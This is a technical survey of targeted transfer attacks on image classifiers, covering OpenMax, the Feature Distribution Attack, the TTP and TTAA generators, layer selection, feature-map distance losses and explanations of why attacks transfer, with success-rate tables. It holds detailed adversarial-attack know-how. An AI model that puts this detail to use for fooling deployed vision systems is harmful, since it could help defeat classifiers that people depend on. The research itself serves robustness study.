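A softmax classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes, even an image of random noise. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, replaces the softmax and adds an "unknown" option. It stores the mean of each class's logits, called the mean activation vector, and uses it to estimate whether a new image plausibly belongs to that class. Bendale and Boult reported that this made networks more robust to adversarial images.

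Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, ran LOTS against GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with each kind of output layer. The attack's target was either an artificial vector, with a logit of 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class, or the mean activation vector of the target class. They started from eight photographs and four unrecognisable patterns, and tried to turn each into every possible class. The table averages the success rates over the twelve starting images.

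| Output layer | Artificial class vector | Mean activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| OpenMax | 79.9% | 98.3% |

The artificial vector did worst on a photograph of a marmot, where it reached 64.5% of the classes under OpenMax, compared with 99.5% for the mean activation vectors. This is probably because logits of 100 and −100 don't resemble those of any real class, so moving towards them can make OpenMax less likely to match an image to a known class. OpenMax itself uses the mean activation vectors as reference points.

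The mean was slightly worse than the artificial vector with the softmax layer, so the mean's advantage came from how this defence works and does not show that averages are better anchors in general. Rozsa and colleagues expected the mean of any handful of correctly classified images to work about as well as the stored vectors, but they did not test this. The attacker knew the network's weights, as in the face experiments.

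### The Feature Distribution Attack

The Feature Distribution Attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues published in 2020, brought class-wide information to transfer attacks. Instead of using an anchor point, the attacker trains a small binary classifier $g_{\ell,c}$ for a class $c$ and a layer $\ell$. It estimates the probability that the surrogate's features at that layer come from class $c$. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units and a single output. The attacker trains it on features from the whole ImageNet training set and leaves the surrogate unchanged.

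Such a classifier can give a high probability to both clusters of aircraft and a low one to the gap between them. However, it learns only what separates aircraft from other images, not how common a given set of features is among aircraft, so an attack could reach a high score with features that no real photograph has.

To attack an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker connects the classifier to the truncated surrogate and adjusts the pixels by gradient steps. With $q_c(x') = g_{\ell,c}(F_\ell(x'))$ for the estimated probability of class $c$, the three versions of the attack have these objectives:

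- FDA maximises the probability of the target class, $q_t(x')$.
- FDA+ms also minimises the probability of the original class. It maximises $\lambda\, q_t(x') - (1-\lambda)\, q_y(x')$ with $\lambda = 0.8$.
- FDA+fd also rewards features that differ from those of the clean image. It maximises
$$q_t(x') + \eta\, \frac{\|F_\ell(x') - F_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|F_\ell(x)\|_2}, \qquad \eta = 10^{-6}.$$

The second term can eventually steer the image even though its weight $\eta$ is very small. In practice, the attack uses cross-entropy for the first term, whose gradient fades as $q_t$ approaches 1. Each step rescales the total gradient, so the second term's influence grows as the first term's gradient fades.

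The table below gives targeted success rates for attacks that all used momentum, ten steps and a budget of 16 out of 255. Inkawhich and colleagues used only images that both the surrogate and the victim classified correctly, and drew each image's target at random from all 1,000 classes.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
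|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, label-based | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA+ms | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA+fd | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

In 2019, the single-image Activation Attack had a success rate of only 2.57% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, with a slightly larger budget. Even the plain version of FDA was about seven times as successful. Moving away from the starting point helped further. FDA+ms raised the error rate on this pair from 64.3% to 91.9%, while FDA+fd raised it only to 81.7% but hit the chosen class more often.

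The gap over the label-based attack is large partly because that attack was a weak baseline, which used cross-entropy and stopped after ten steps. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, FDA+fd reached 24.3%, while the logit attack by Zhao and colleagues, which ran for many more steps, reached 72.5%, though on different test images. Inkawhich and colleagues also did not test a plain class mean, so their results cannot show how much of the gain over the Activation Attack comes from using many examples and how much comes from learning the shape of the class.

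The method's performance also depends on the surrogate. In preliminary tests with ten target classes, the best attack averaged 34% from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and only 2.3% from VGG-19. The 1,000-class test therefore did not use VGG-19 as a surrogate.

The attacker's main burden is training a classifier for every combination of layer and class. To find the best layer, Inkawhich and colleagues trained ten classifiers at each of 38 layers across the three networks, or 380 in total. They then trained 1,000 more for the best layer of DenseNet-121 and another 1,000 for ResNet-50.

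The classifiers are also large. The chosen ResNet-50 layer outputs about 200,000 numbers for a standard image, so connecting them to 200 hidden units takes about 40 million weights, more than in all of ResNet-50. An attacker with only a few target classes has much less training to do and can reuse each classifier on any number of images. A later version of the attack combines several layers.

### Generators that learn a target class

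The attacks described so far optimise each image separately. A generator is a network that learns to produce the perturbations. Once trained for a target class, it can turn any image into an attack in a single forward pass. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained such a generator, called TTP, to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images match its outputs for real images of the target class.

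In each training round, the generator perturbs a batch of ordinary images and an augmented copy of the batch, in which the images have undergone random changes such as rotation, cropping or colour shifts. A smoothing filter removes fine-grained noise, and clipping enforces the budget. The frozen surrogate then processes both perturbed batches and a batch of real target images. Let $p'$ be the softmax of the surrogate's output for a perturbed image and $q$ the same for a target image. The main loss is

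$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p'), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{aug}} + \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{sim}} .$$

The second term applies the same loss to the augmented batch. The third pushes the cosine similarities between perturbed images and their perturbed augmented copies to follow the same pattern as those among real target images.

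With a surrogate trained on ImageNet labels, the outputs in these formulas are the 1,000 class scores, so TTP is close to a label-based attack. The main difference is that the generator is trained to match the whole pattern of scores that real target images receive, including those for similar classes. TTP is also close to matching an average, because training pairs each perturbed image with randomly drawn target images and the generator must fit them all. Averaged over the target images, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p')$ is smallest when $p'$ equals the mean of their probabilities. The average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, q)$ is smallest when $p'$ is the softmax of their mean logits, which is what the mean activation vector gives for a class.

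The loss does not require class scores. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators on the features of MoCo, a network that learns from unlabelled images. These generators transferred better than earlier ones that relied on a surrogate trained with labels.

The direct comparison with the Feature Distribution Attack uses that attack's ten target classes, a perturbation budget of 16, and 450 source images per target. The table also includes CDA, an earlier generator trained with a label loss.

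| Surrogate and victim | FDA+fd | Multi-layer FDA | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 34.0% | 48.3% | 53.7% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 21.0% | 48.3% | 75.7% | 84.4% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-50 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 17.1% | 47.1% |

TTP's lead over both feature attacks is not all due to matching a distribution, because a generator trained with a label loss also beat them. CDA is the fairer comparison, and TTP's advantage over it ranges from about 9 to 30 percentage points. Part of that advantage comes from random changes to the training images. TTP's average success rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 was 78.8% with these changes and 63.5% without them. In a harder test, on a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, TTP with only its main loss had more than twice the success rate of the generators trained with label losses.

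TTP's training set had 50,000 source images and 1,300 photographs of the target class. The choice of source images mattered little, since generators trained on paintings did about as well on ImageNet photographs. The attacker needs a separate generator for each target class. With 100 targets, TTP averaged 77.5% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 60.3% for CDA.

In 2023, Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, added an explicit feature term. Their method, TTAA, keeps TTP's main loss on the surrogate's outputs and adds a second network, the feature discriminator. This network receives features from a middle layer of the surrogate and learns to tell real target images from perturbed ones. With $D(r')$ for the probability it gives that a perturbed image's features $r'$ are real, the generator minimises

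$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{label}} - \sum_i \log D(r'_i).$$

The two networks train in turn. The discriminator resembles the binary classifiers of the Feature Distribution Attack, but it keeps learning from the generator's latest images. If the generator finds features that score highly without resembling the target class, the discriminator can learn to reject them. During training, TTAA deletes random squares from the perturbation to keep the generator from concentrating the changes in one part of the image.

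With a perturbation budget of 16, TTAA had a targeted success rate of 95.1% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, compared with 41.2% for TTP. The gap was smaller for other surrogates. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTAA reached 90.5% and TTP 78.6%, and from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, TTAA reached 81.7% and TTP 62.8%. Wang and colleagues also tested the components separately on three model pairs, and adding the feature term to the output loss improved transfer in all three.

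When paintings replaced ImageNet photographs as the source images, TTAA's success rate from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 fell from 95.1% to 39.1%, slightly below TTP's 42.5%. The experiments covered only the great grey owl, the goose and the French bulldog as target classes, and success can vary widely between classes. In Naseer and colleagues' tests from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, TTP succeeded 56.7% of the time with the owl as the target and 94.9% with the hippopotamus.

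## Choosing the layers to match and the distance between feature maps

After picking an anchor, an attacker must choose which layer or layers to match and how to measure the distance between feature maps. With one pair of ImageNet networks, matching five layers instead of one doubled the targeted success rate. In other tests, replacing the Euclidean distance with another measure at a single layer more than doubled the rate.

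### How success changes with depth

Inkawhich and colleagues ran the Activation Attack from evenly spaced layers in each surrogate and kept the other settings fixed. On CIFAR-10, transfer was best from the deep layers of DenseNet-121, peaking at layer 21 on the paper's scale, and from the middle layers of VGG-19, peaking at layer 6. They tested each surrogate against two victim models, and the curve of attack success against layer depth had the same shape for both.

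This regularity lets an attacker choose the layer without using the real victim. The attacker takes two models of their own, a surrogate and a stand-in victim, and attacks the stand-in using each of the surrogate's layers in turn. The layer that transfers best to the stand-in should also work best against the real victim. The evidence comes from convolutional networks that share a training set, so a different layer could be best for a very different victim.

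On ImageNet, the Feature Distribution Attack's targeted success also peaked at an intermediate layer of every surrogate model, and the best layer stayed the same when the victim model changed. Attacks that used the earliest layers caused many errors but seldom produced the target label. Inkawhich and colleagues found the best layers in tests with ten classes, and those for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 worked about as well with all 1,000 classes.

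The best layer depends on the attack, though sometimes only slightly. In ResNet-50, the Feature Distribution Attack and the attacks that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2021 all worked best from the 12th of 16 blocks. In VGG-19, their best layers were the 14th and 13th of 16 convolutional layers, respectively, and in DenseNet-121 they were the 42nd and 56th of 58 layers. The best layer also depends on the dataset. The Activation Attack worked best from deep layers of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, but from early and middle layers on ImageNet. An attacker therefore has to repeat the search for each surrogate, attack and dataset, but probably not for each victim.

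More recent work on other attacks also reports that the choice of layer matters. *NAT* (2025), which disrupts individual neurons, describes the choice as critical for transfer and dependent on the surrogate. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) attacks 3D point-cloud classifiers. Its attacks transferred best when they targeted the second of the surrogate's four convolutional layers, which the paper attributes to the first layer having learned too little and the last two being too specific to the surrogate.

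### Choosing a layer from the surrogate alone

An attacker with only one model has no stand-in victim. Huang, Katsman and colleagues offered a way round this in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). Their attack is untargeted and improves an adversarial image $\tilde{x}$ that some other attack has already produced. Write $\Delta_\ell(x') = F_\ell(x') - F_\ell(x)$ for the change in the surrogate's features at layer $\ell$. The Intermediate Level Attack goes back to the clean image and solves

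$$\max_{x'} \; \Delta_\ell(x') \cdot \Delta_\ell(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The dot product grows when the new change in features is longer or closer in direction to the first attack's change. The budget limits how far the pixels can move, but perturbations of the same size can move the features by very different amounts, and the attack searches for one that moves them further.

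To choose the layer, the attacker runs the attack once for each candidate layer. For each resulting image, the attacker computes the ratio $\|\Delta_k(x')\|_2 / \|\Delta_k(\tilde{x})\|_2$ at every layer $k$ of the surrogate and plots it against $k$. The attacker then picks the latest candidate whose curve has a peak. For ResNet-18, with candidates numbered from 0 to 6, this is layer 4.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with four surrogates, three victims for each and two starting attacks. It picked the best layer in 19 of the 24 combinations, and all five misses had GoogLeNet as the surrogate. In those misses, victim accuracy was higher than with the best layer by at most 1.3 percentage points when the momentum attack was the starting point, and by up to 7.3 points with the other starting attack. Replacing the last ten of twenty momentum steps on ResNet-18 with ten steps of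 the Intermediate Level Attack lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy from 35.1% to 30.4%.

*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) extended the method by using the feature changes from every step of the starting attack, not just the last. Neither result shows how to choose a layer for matching an anchor. An untargeted attack can benefit from almost any large change in the features, whereas a targeted attack has to move them into a particular region. Huang and colleagues left targeted perturbations to future work.

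Another way to choose a layer using only the surrogate is to measure how well it separates the classes. On CIFAR-10, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the best layers for the Activation Attack had clearly larger angles between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The layer with the largest difference was not always the best, so this measure can only narrow the choice.

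*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) chooses the layers automatically when the attacker has several surrogate image encoders. At the start of each attack stage, it ranks the candidate layers by how consistent their gradients are across the surrogates. It then picks high-ranking layers that are spaced apart in the network, because neighbouring layers hold much the same information.

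### Matching several layers at once

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, extended the Feature Distribution Attack from one layer to a set $\mathcal{L}$ of $N$ layers. They called the result FDA(N). With $g_{\ell,t}$ again for the classifier of target class $t$ at layer $\ell$, the full objective is

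$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \lambda_\ell \left[ g_{\ell,t}\big(F_\ell(x')\big) + \eta\, \frac{\|F_\ell(x') - F_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|F_\ell(x)\|_2} \right] - \gamma\, J(x', t).$$

The bracketed expression is the FDA+fd objective at one layer, and every layer gets the same weight, $\lambda_\ell = 1/N$. The optional last term is the usual label-based loss, cross-entropy on the surrogate's output. Inkawhich and colleagues added it because the class probabilities at the best transfer layer correlated poorly with the surrogate's final output. An image could have a high target-class probability at an intermediate layer and still be classified as something else.

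A ResNet-50 with 14 candidate layers has 2,002 possible sets of five. Inkawhich and colleagues used a greedy search rather than testing them all. They attacked 200 held-out images from each layer alone and kept the layer with the highest targeted success. They then paired it with each of the other layers, kept the best pair, and continued until adding a fifth layer raised success only slightly. This takes 60 trials. A greedy search can miss the best set because it never drops a layer it has added.

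For ResNet-50, the search began with the 12th of the 16 blocks, which had been best for the single-layer attack, and then added the 7th, 9th, 13th and 6th. For DenseNet-121, it chose the 36th, 18th, 28th, 50th and 16th of the 58 layers. The search used DenseNet-121 as the stand-in victim for ResNet-50, and vice versa. The attackers kept the same sets of layers for every other victim.

The table gives targeted success rates for 75,000 attacks on each pair of models, with a budget of 16 out of 255, ten steps and random target labels.

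| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, label-based | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| One layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| One layer and cross-entropy | 40.3% | 24.9% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Five layers and cross-entropy | 57.9% | 43.5% | 50.1% | 48.0% |

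The layer search never used VGG-16, so the VGG-16 columns are the cleaner test. Going from one layer to the full attack improves results there as much as on the tuned pairs, roughly threefold when ResNet-50 is the source model, so tuning on the victim does not explain the improvement. The label-based attack is again a weak baseline.

When attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, adding a second and a third layer raised the success rate only from 20.4% to about 22%. Adding the fourth, the only one of the five layers in the last part of the network, raised it to 43.7%. With the cross-entropy term already in place, the same layer raised the rate only from 41.7% to 49.4%, so the layer and the term seem to have partly the same effect. This is consistent with measurements inside the networks, which showed that after the single-layer attack, the estimated probability of the target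 class was high in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few.

The cross-entropy term slightly lowered the error rate for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, from 94.2% to 90.9%, which hardly matters to an attacker who wants a particular label.

Inkawhich and colleagues also compared adding layers with adding surrogate models. They ran the label-based momentum attack on up to five models at once, and FDA(N) with cross-entropy, computed on one model, still beat it by a wide margin in almost every case. The label-based attack improved most when the added surrogate came from the victim's own family, such as VGG-19 when the victim was VGG-16.

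Two further experiments removed some of the usual restrictions:

- Starting from random noise, with no pixel budget and 200 steps, the attack with four layers and cross-entropy made DenseNet-121 output the target label 65.8% of the time. A label-based attack managed 10.1%. Both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.
- If the attacker could send the victim 2,000 queries per image, and used the transferred perturbation to guide them, success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 57.9% to 92.9%. With the label-based perturbation as the guide it rose from 3.0% to 14.9%.

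The multi-layer attack multiplies the number of classifiers needed, which was already the main burden of the original attack. With five layers and 1,000 target classes, it needs 5,000 classifiers per surrogate. To offset this, Inkawhich and colleagues made each classifier smaller by replacing its two fully connected layers with two convolutional ones. At the 12th block of ResNet-50, this cuts a classifier from about 40 million weights to about 1.3 million.

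Working on intermediate features doesn't guarantee better targeted transfer. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues concludes that manipulating these features consistently beats manipulating the logits, but its averages are mixed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit attack averaged 14.8% over 13 models and defences. Feature-space fine-tuning, which strengthens target-class features and suppresses those of the original class at a middle layer, averaged 13.3%. Clean Feature Mixup averaged 37.7%, but it blends the features of clean images into those of the attacked image rather than pulling them to an anchor. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* improves on fine-tuning by averaging the images produced along the way, because fine-tuning alone tends to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss.

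### Why position matters in a Euclidean distance

A convolutional layer outputs a feature map, a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. For a standard-size image, the 12th block of ResNet-50 outputs a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. Each number belongs to a different channel, which measures how strongly one kind of pattern is present at each position. If a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right, its features also move from left to right across the grid.

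Euclidean distance can place a feature map that lacks a feature closer to the target than one that has the feature in a different position. For example, suppose a single channel detects floppy ears over four positions. The attacked image has ears on the far left, giving the map $[1,0,0,0]$, and the target image has ears on the far right, giving $[0,0,0,1]$. The distance between these maps is $\sqrt{1+1} = 1.41$, but an empty map, $[0,0,0,0]$, is only 1 away from the target. An attack that minimises Euclidean distance will therefore start by erasing the ears, even though the target image also has them.

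The mean and the variance of the two maps are the same, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac{3}{16}$, because neither depends on the order of the entries.

Gao and colleagues point out that the Activation Attack worsens the misalignment by choosing the target photograph furthest from the clean image. For a cat on the left, the furthest dog is likely to be on the right, so part of the optimization goes into moving features across the grid. The problem occurs only in layers that keep a grid. The 2,048 features that feed ResNet-50's final layer no longer have positions, so comparing them by Euclidean distance causes no misalignment.

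### Pair-wise and Global-wise Alignment

Gao and colleagues proposed treating a feature map as an unordered collection of vectors, one for each of its $M$ positions. Let $s_1, \dots, s_M$ be the vectors from the attacked image's map, and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ those from the target image's map. Pair-wise Alignment uses a standard statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, to assess whether the two collections could come from the same distribution. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) had already used this statistic to match high-level features.

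The idea is to apply some function $\phi$ to every list, average the results for each image, and measure how far apart the averages are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \phi(s_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \phi(t_j) \right\|^2 .$$

Multiplying out the square, and writing $k(s,t)$ for the dot product $\phi(s)\cdot\phi(t)$, gives the Pair-wise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j).$$

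The attacker never has to compute $\phi$, only the function $k$, called the kernel. Each sum runs over all pairs of positions, so rearranging the positions changes nothing. The choice of kernel decides which properties of the two collections count:

- The linear kernel, $k(s,t) = s \cdot t$, leaves the lists as they are. The loss is then the squared distance between the two sets of channel means.
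- The quadratic kernel, $k(s,t) = (s \cdot t)^2$, compares the average product of every pair of channels. It registers which patterns occur together at the same position.
- The Gaussian kernel, $k(s,t) = \exp(-\|s-t\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, is sensitive to any difference between the two distributions.

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that the quadratic version equals the loss that style-transfer programs use to give a photograph the look of a painting. Those programs match textures and brush strokes regardless of where they occur in the picture. However, the loss can be zero for two different sets of features. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) notes that it captures only second-order statistics and has the same value for a set of features as for that set with every sign reversed.

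Global-wise Alignment is cheaper. With 196 positions, each sum in the Pair-wise loss has 38,416 terms. The Global-wise loss needs only the mean $\mu$ and the variance $v$ of each channel over the positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \|\mu_S - \mu_T\| + \|v_S - v_T\| ,$$

where $S$ and $T$ stand for the attacked and the target image. Its first term is the square root of the linear Pair-wise loss. Taking the root changes the length of a gradient but not its direction, so the variance term is the real difference between the two.

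*Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) uses cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) instead of Euclidean distance because different layers produce values of different sizes, which makes their Euclidean distances hard to compare. Cosine distance would therefore help an attack that adds up distances from several layers. But if the attacker flattens the whole feature map into one vector, cosine distance depends on position as much as Euclidean distance does.

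The table applies each measure to three small cases. In the first, a feature moves from $[1,0,0,0]$ to $[0,0,0,1]$. In the second, it doubles in strength, from $[1,0,0,0]$ to $[2,0,0,0]$. The third compares two maps, each with two channels and two positions. One map has both features at the first position, and the other has one feature at each position.

| Measure | Feature moved | Feature doubled | Features separated |
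|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Cosine distance | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pair-wise, linear | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Pair-wise, quadratic | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Global-wise | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

Only the quadratic Pair-wise loss is unaffected by the move but still changes with the separation. This could matter for recognising objects, because an ear next to an eye is better evidence of a dog than an ear and an eye in opposite corners. Some attacks on vision-language models instead use optimal transport, which pairs each position in one map with similar positions in the other.

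### Results for random target labels

Gao and colleagues compared the losses in the same 20-step ImageNet test in which the Activation Attack did worse than the label-based momentum attack. For each attack, they used the target image that gave the largest loss among 20 from the target class. The table shows the targeted success rate for one victim per surrogate.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 |
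|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, label-based | 2.44% | 3.96% | 1.16% | 0.56% |
| Euclidean (Activation Attack) | 1.78% | 1.96% | 0.38% | 0.28% |
| Global-wise | 4.22% | 3.92% | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| Pair-wise, Gaussian | 2.42% | 1.68% | 0.52% | 0.38% |
| Pair-wise, linear | 4.40% | 3.10% | 0.34% | 0.32% |
| Pair-wise, quadratic | 6.08% | 7.36% | 1.00% | 0.86% |

The quadratic loss beat the Euclidean distance in all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim, by a factor of 2.3 to 5.6. Some of that gap may be due to the different target images or to the layers, which Gao and colleagues picked for their high success rates. When they varied the layer in a separate test with easier targets, the new losses still beat the Euclidean distance at most depths.

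How feature matching compares with the label-based attack depends on the surrogate. With VGG-19 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Euclidean matching never had more than half the success rate of the label-based attack. From VGG-19 to ResNet-50, for example, it reached 0.16%, compared with 0.68% for the label-based attack. The quadratic loss did better, but it was still slightly behind the label-based attack on all three victim models when the surrogate was VGG-19. With Inception-v3, it was ahead on all three, but by no more than 0.3 percentage points, or 15 images out of 5,000. It clearly beat the label-based attack only when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50.

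The low success rate is again partly due to failures on the surrogate itself. For the quadratic loss from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121, Gao and colleagues report that 3.37% of the successes on the surrogate carried over to the victim. The overall success rate was 0.86%, so the attack can have produced the target label on Inception-v3 for at most about a quarter of the images. Inkawhich and colleagues had added their cross-entropy term to address the same weakness, but Gao and colleagues did not try one.

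The Gaussian kernel did worse than the quadratic one in every pair, even though in theory it detects more differences. Gao and colleagues also tried the kernel $(s \cdot t + c)^2$, which brings the channel means back into the comparison as $c$ grows. On easy targets, success was highest at $c = 0$ and fell steadily as $c$ increased. They did not test cosine distance.

The new distances need one target photograph and no training, but they are much less effective than a learned description of the class. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the quadratic loss reached 7.36%, while FDA(N), with a smaller budget and half as many steps, reached 19.4% using one layer and 38.6% using five.

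## Why matched features can carry over to another model

An attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate alone, so its success on a victim with other weights, and often another architecture, needs explaining. Researchers have proposed three accounts:

- **Shared features.** Networks trained on similar data learn similar features, so an image that gains aircraft features in one network gains them in others.
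- **Overfitting to the output.** A network's last layers hold detail peculiar to that network. Label-based attacks exploit this detail, and attacks on earlier layers avoid it.
- **Distance.** Feature matching simply moves the image further from where it started, so other networks are more likely to get it wrong.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results. Distance alone should raise the victim's error rate without favouring the chosen label. Shared features should also raise the targeted success rate. If the attack overfits to the surrogate, its results should improve on the surrogate but not on the victim.

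### Moving an image towards another class's mean

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved a result about perturbations made without a surrogate model. They considered classifiers that separate two classes by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the features. For a neural network, $\phi$ is everything below the last layer. The perturbation moves an image in pixel space, in the direction from its own class's mean image to the other class's.

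Whether this fools the classifier depends on what happens to the features. Let $p$ be how far they move towards the other class's mean in feature space, and $q$ how far they move sideways. The unit for both is half the distance between the two means, so $p = 1$ would take an image from its class mean to the midpoint. Let $\Delta$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the line joining the means. The theorem says that the perturbation fools the classifier with non-zero probability if $\Delta$ is much larger than the classifier's error rate and

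$$\mathbb{E}[p] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|q|\big].$$

With $\Delta = 0.5$, the average movement towards the other mean must exceed the average sideways movement by one unit. With $\Delta = 0.8$, only a quarter of the sideways movement counts. In short, a step towards the other class in pixel space must also produce a step towards it in feature space, and that step must raise the last layer's score for the other class.

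Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. They used the same perturbation, of Euclidean length 4, against four kinds of model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | $\Delta$ | Inequality holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
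| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network had the best-aligned last layer but lost the least accuracy, because its earlier layers did not preserve the direction of the shift. This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about attacks on ImageNet, where most surrogates and victims are convolutional. A feature-matching attack also gets its direction from the surrogate's gradients rather than from mean images. To transfer, though, its perturbation must still push the victim's features towards the target class, whatever it does to the surrogate's.

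The requirement can fail even if both models are accurate and learn from the same images. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in every digit. In 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign. Neither pixel reveals the class by itself, so a linear model ignores them, but a quadratic model can multiply them and use the product to tell the digits apart. Before the change, adversarial images transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. The dataset is artificial, so the example proves only that shared training data does not guarantee transfer. The models also have to rely on the same patterns in the data.

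### Training a network on perturbations alone

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether perturbations contain patterns that a second network can use. Following a method that Ilyas and colleagues devised in 2019, they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label and perturbed the image until a classifier output that label. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on the perturbed images and random labels. Nearly all these labels would look wrong to a person, because only the perturbation connects each image to its label.

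The new network labelled 46.8% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Some of this could have come from faint traces of the visible features that people recognise. To check this, the researchers replaced the random labels with a fixed swap, giving all images of one class the label of another. Learning from the visible content would now consistently produce wrong answers, yet accuracy was still 21.9%.

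This test is causal because the researchers controlled which information linked images to labels. It shows that targeted perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class, and that a newly trained network can learn from them. However, the perturbations came from a label-based attack, and the test does not show that all ordinarily trained networks learn the same patterns.

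Another experiment in the same paper was in effect feature matching without a perturbation budget. The researchers started from a random CIFAR-10 photograph and changed its pixels until a surrogate's last-layer features approached those of a chosen test image. They then used a separate, normally trained ResNet-50 to label the result. The surrogates differed in robustness. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images with their correct labels, makes the network robust to perturbations up to a chosen Euclidean length, here called the robustness level.

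| Surrogate's robustness level | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images given the test image's label | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |

Making the surrogate slightly robust helped transfer, but making it highly robust did not. Springer and colleagues concluded that networks share robust features, which still indicate the class after a small perturbation, more widely than fragile ones. The missing limit on perturbation size weakens this conclusion. A robust surrogate's features are harder to change, so matching them takes larger changes to the pixels, and the resulting images look more like the test image. Any classifier might recognise such images more easily.

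### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) removed that weakness in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* by fixing the perturbation budget at 16/255. They ran two experiments on each of their ImageNet ResNet-50 models, which differed in robustness.

One attack was the label-based logit attack, run for 300 steps on 1,000 images with random targets. The other was feature matching. For every combination of ten target images and 990 source images, they minimised the Euclidean distance to the target's features in the surrogate's last layer before the logits. For each of the 9,900 perturbed images, they then computed the cosine similarity between each victim's features for the perturbed image and the target. This directly measures whether a match on the surrogate carries over to the victim.

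| Victim | Targeted success, level 0 | Level 0.1 | Level 1 | Feature similarity, level 0 | Level 0.1 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
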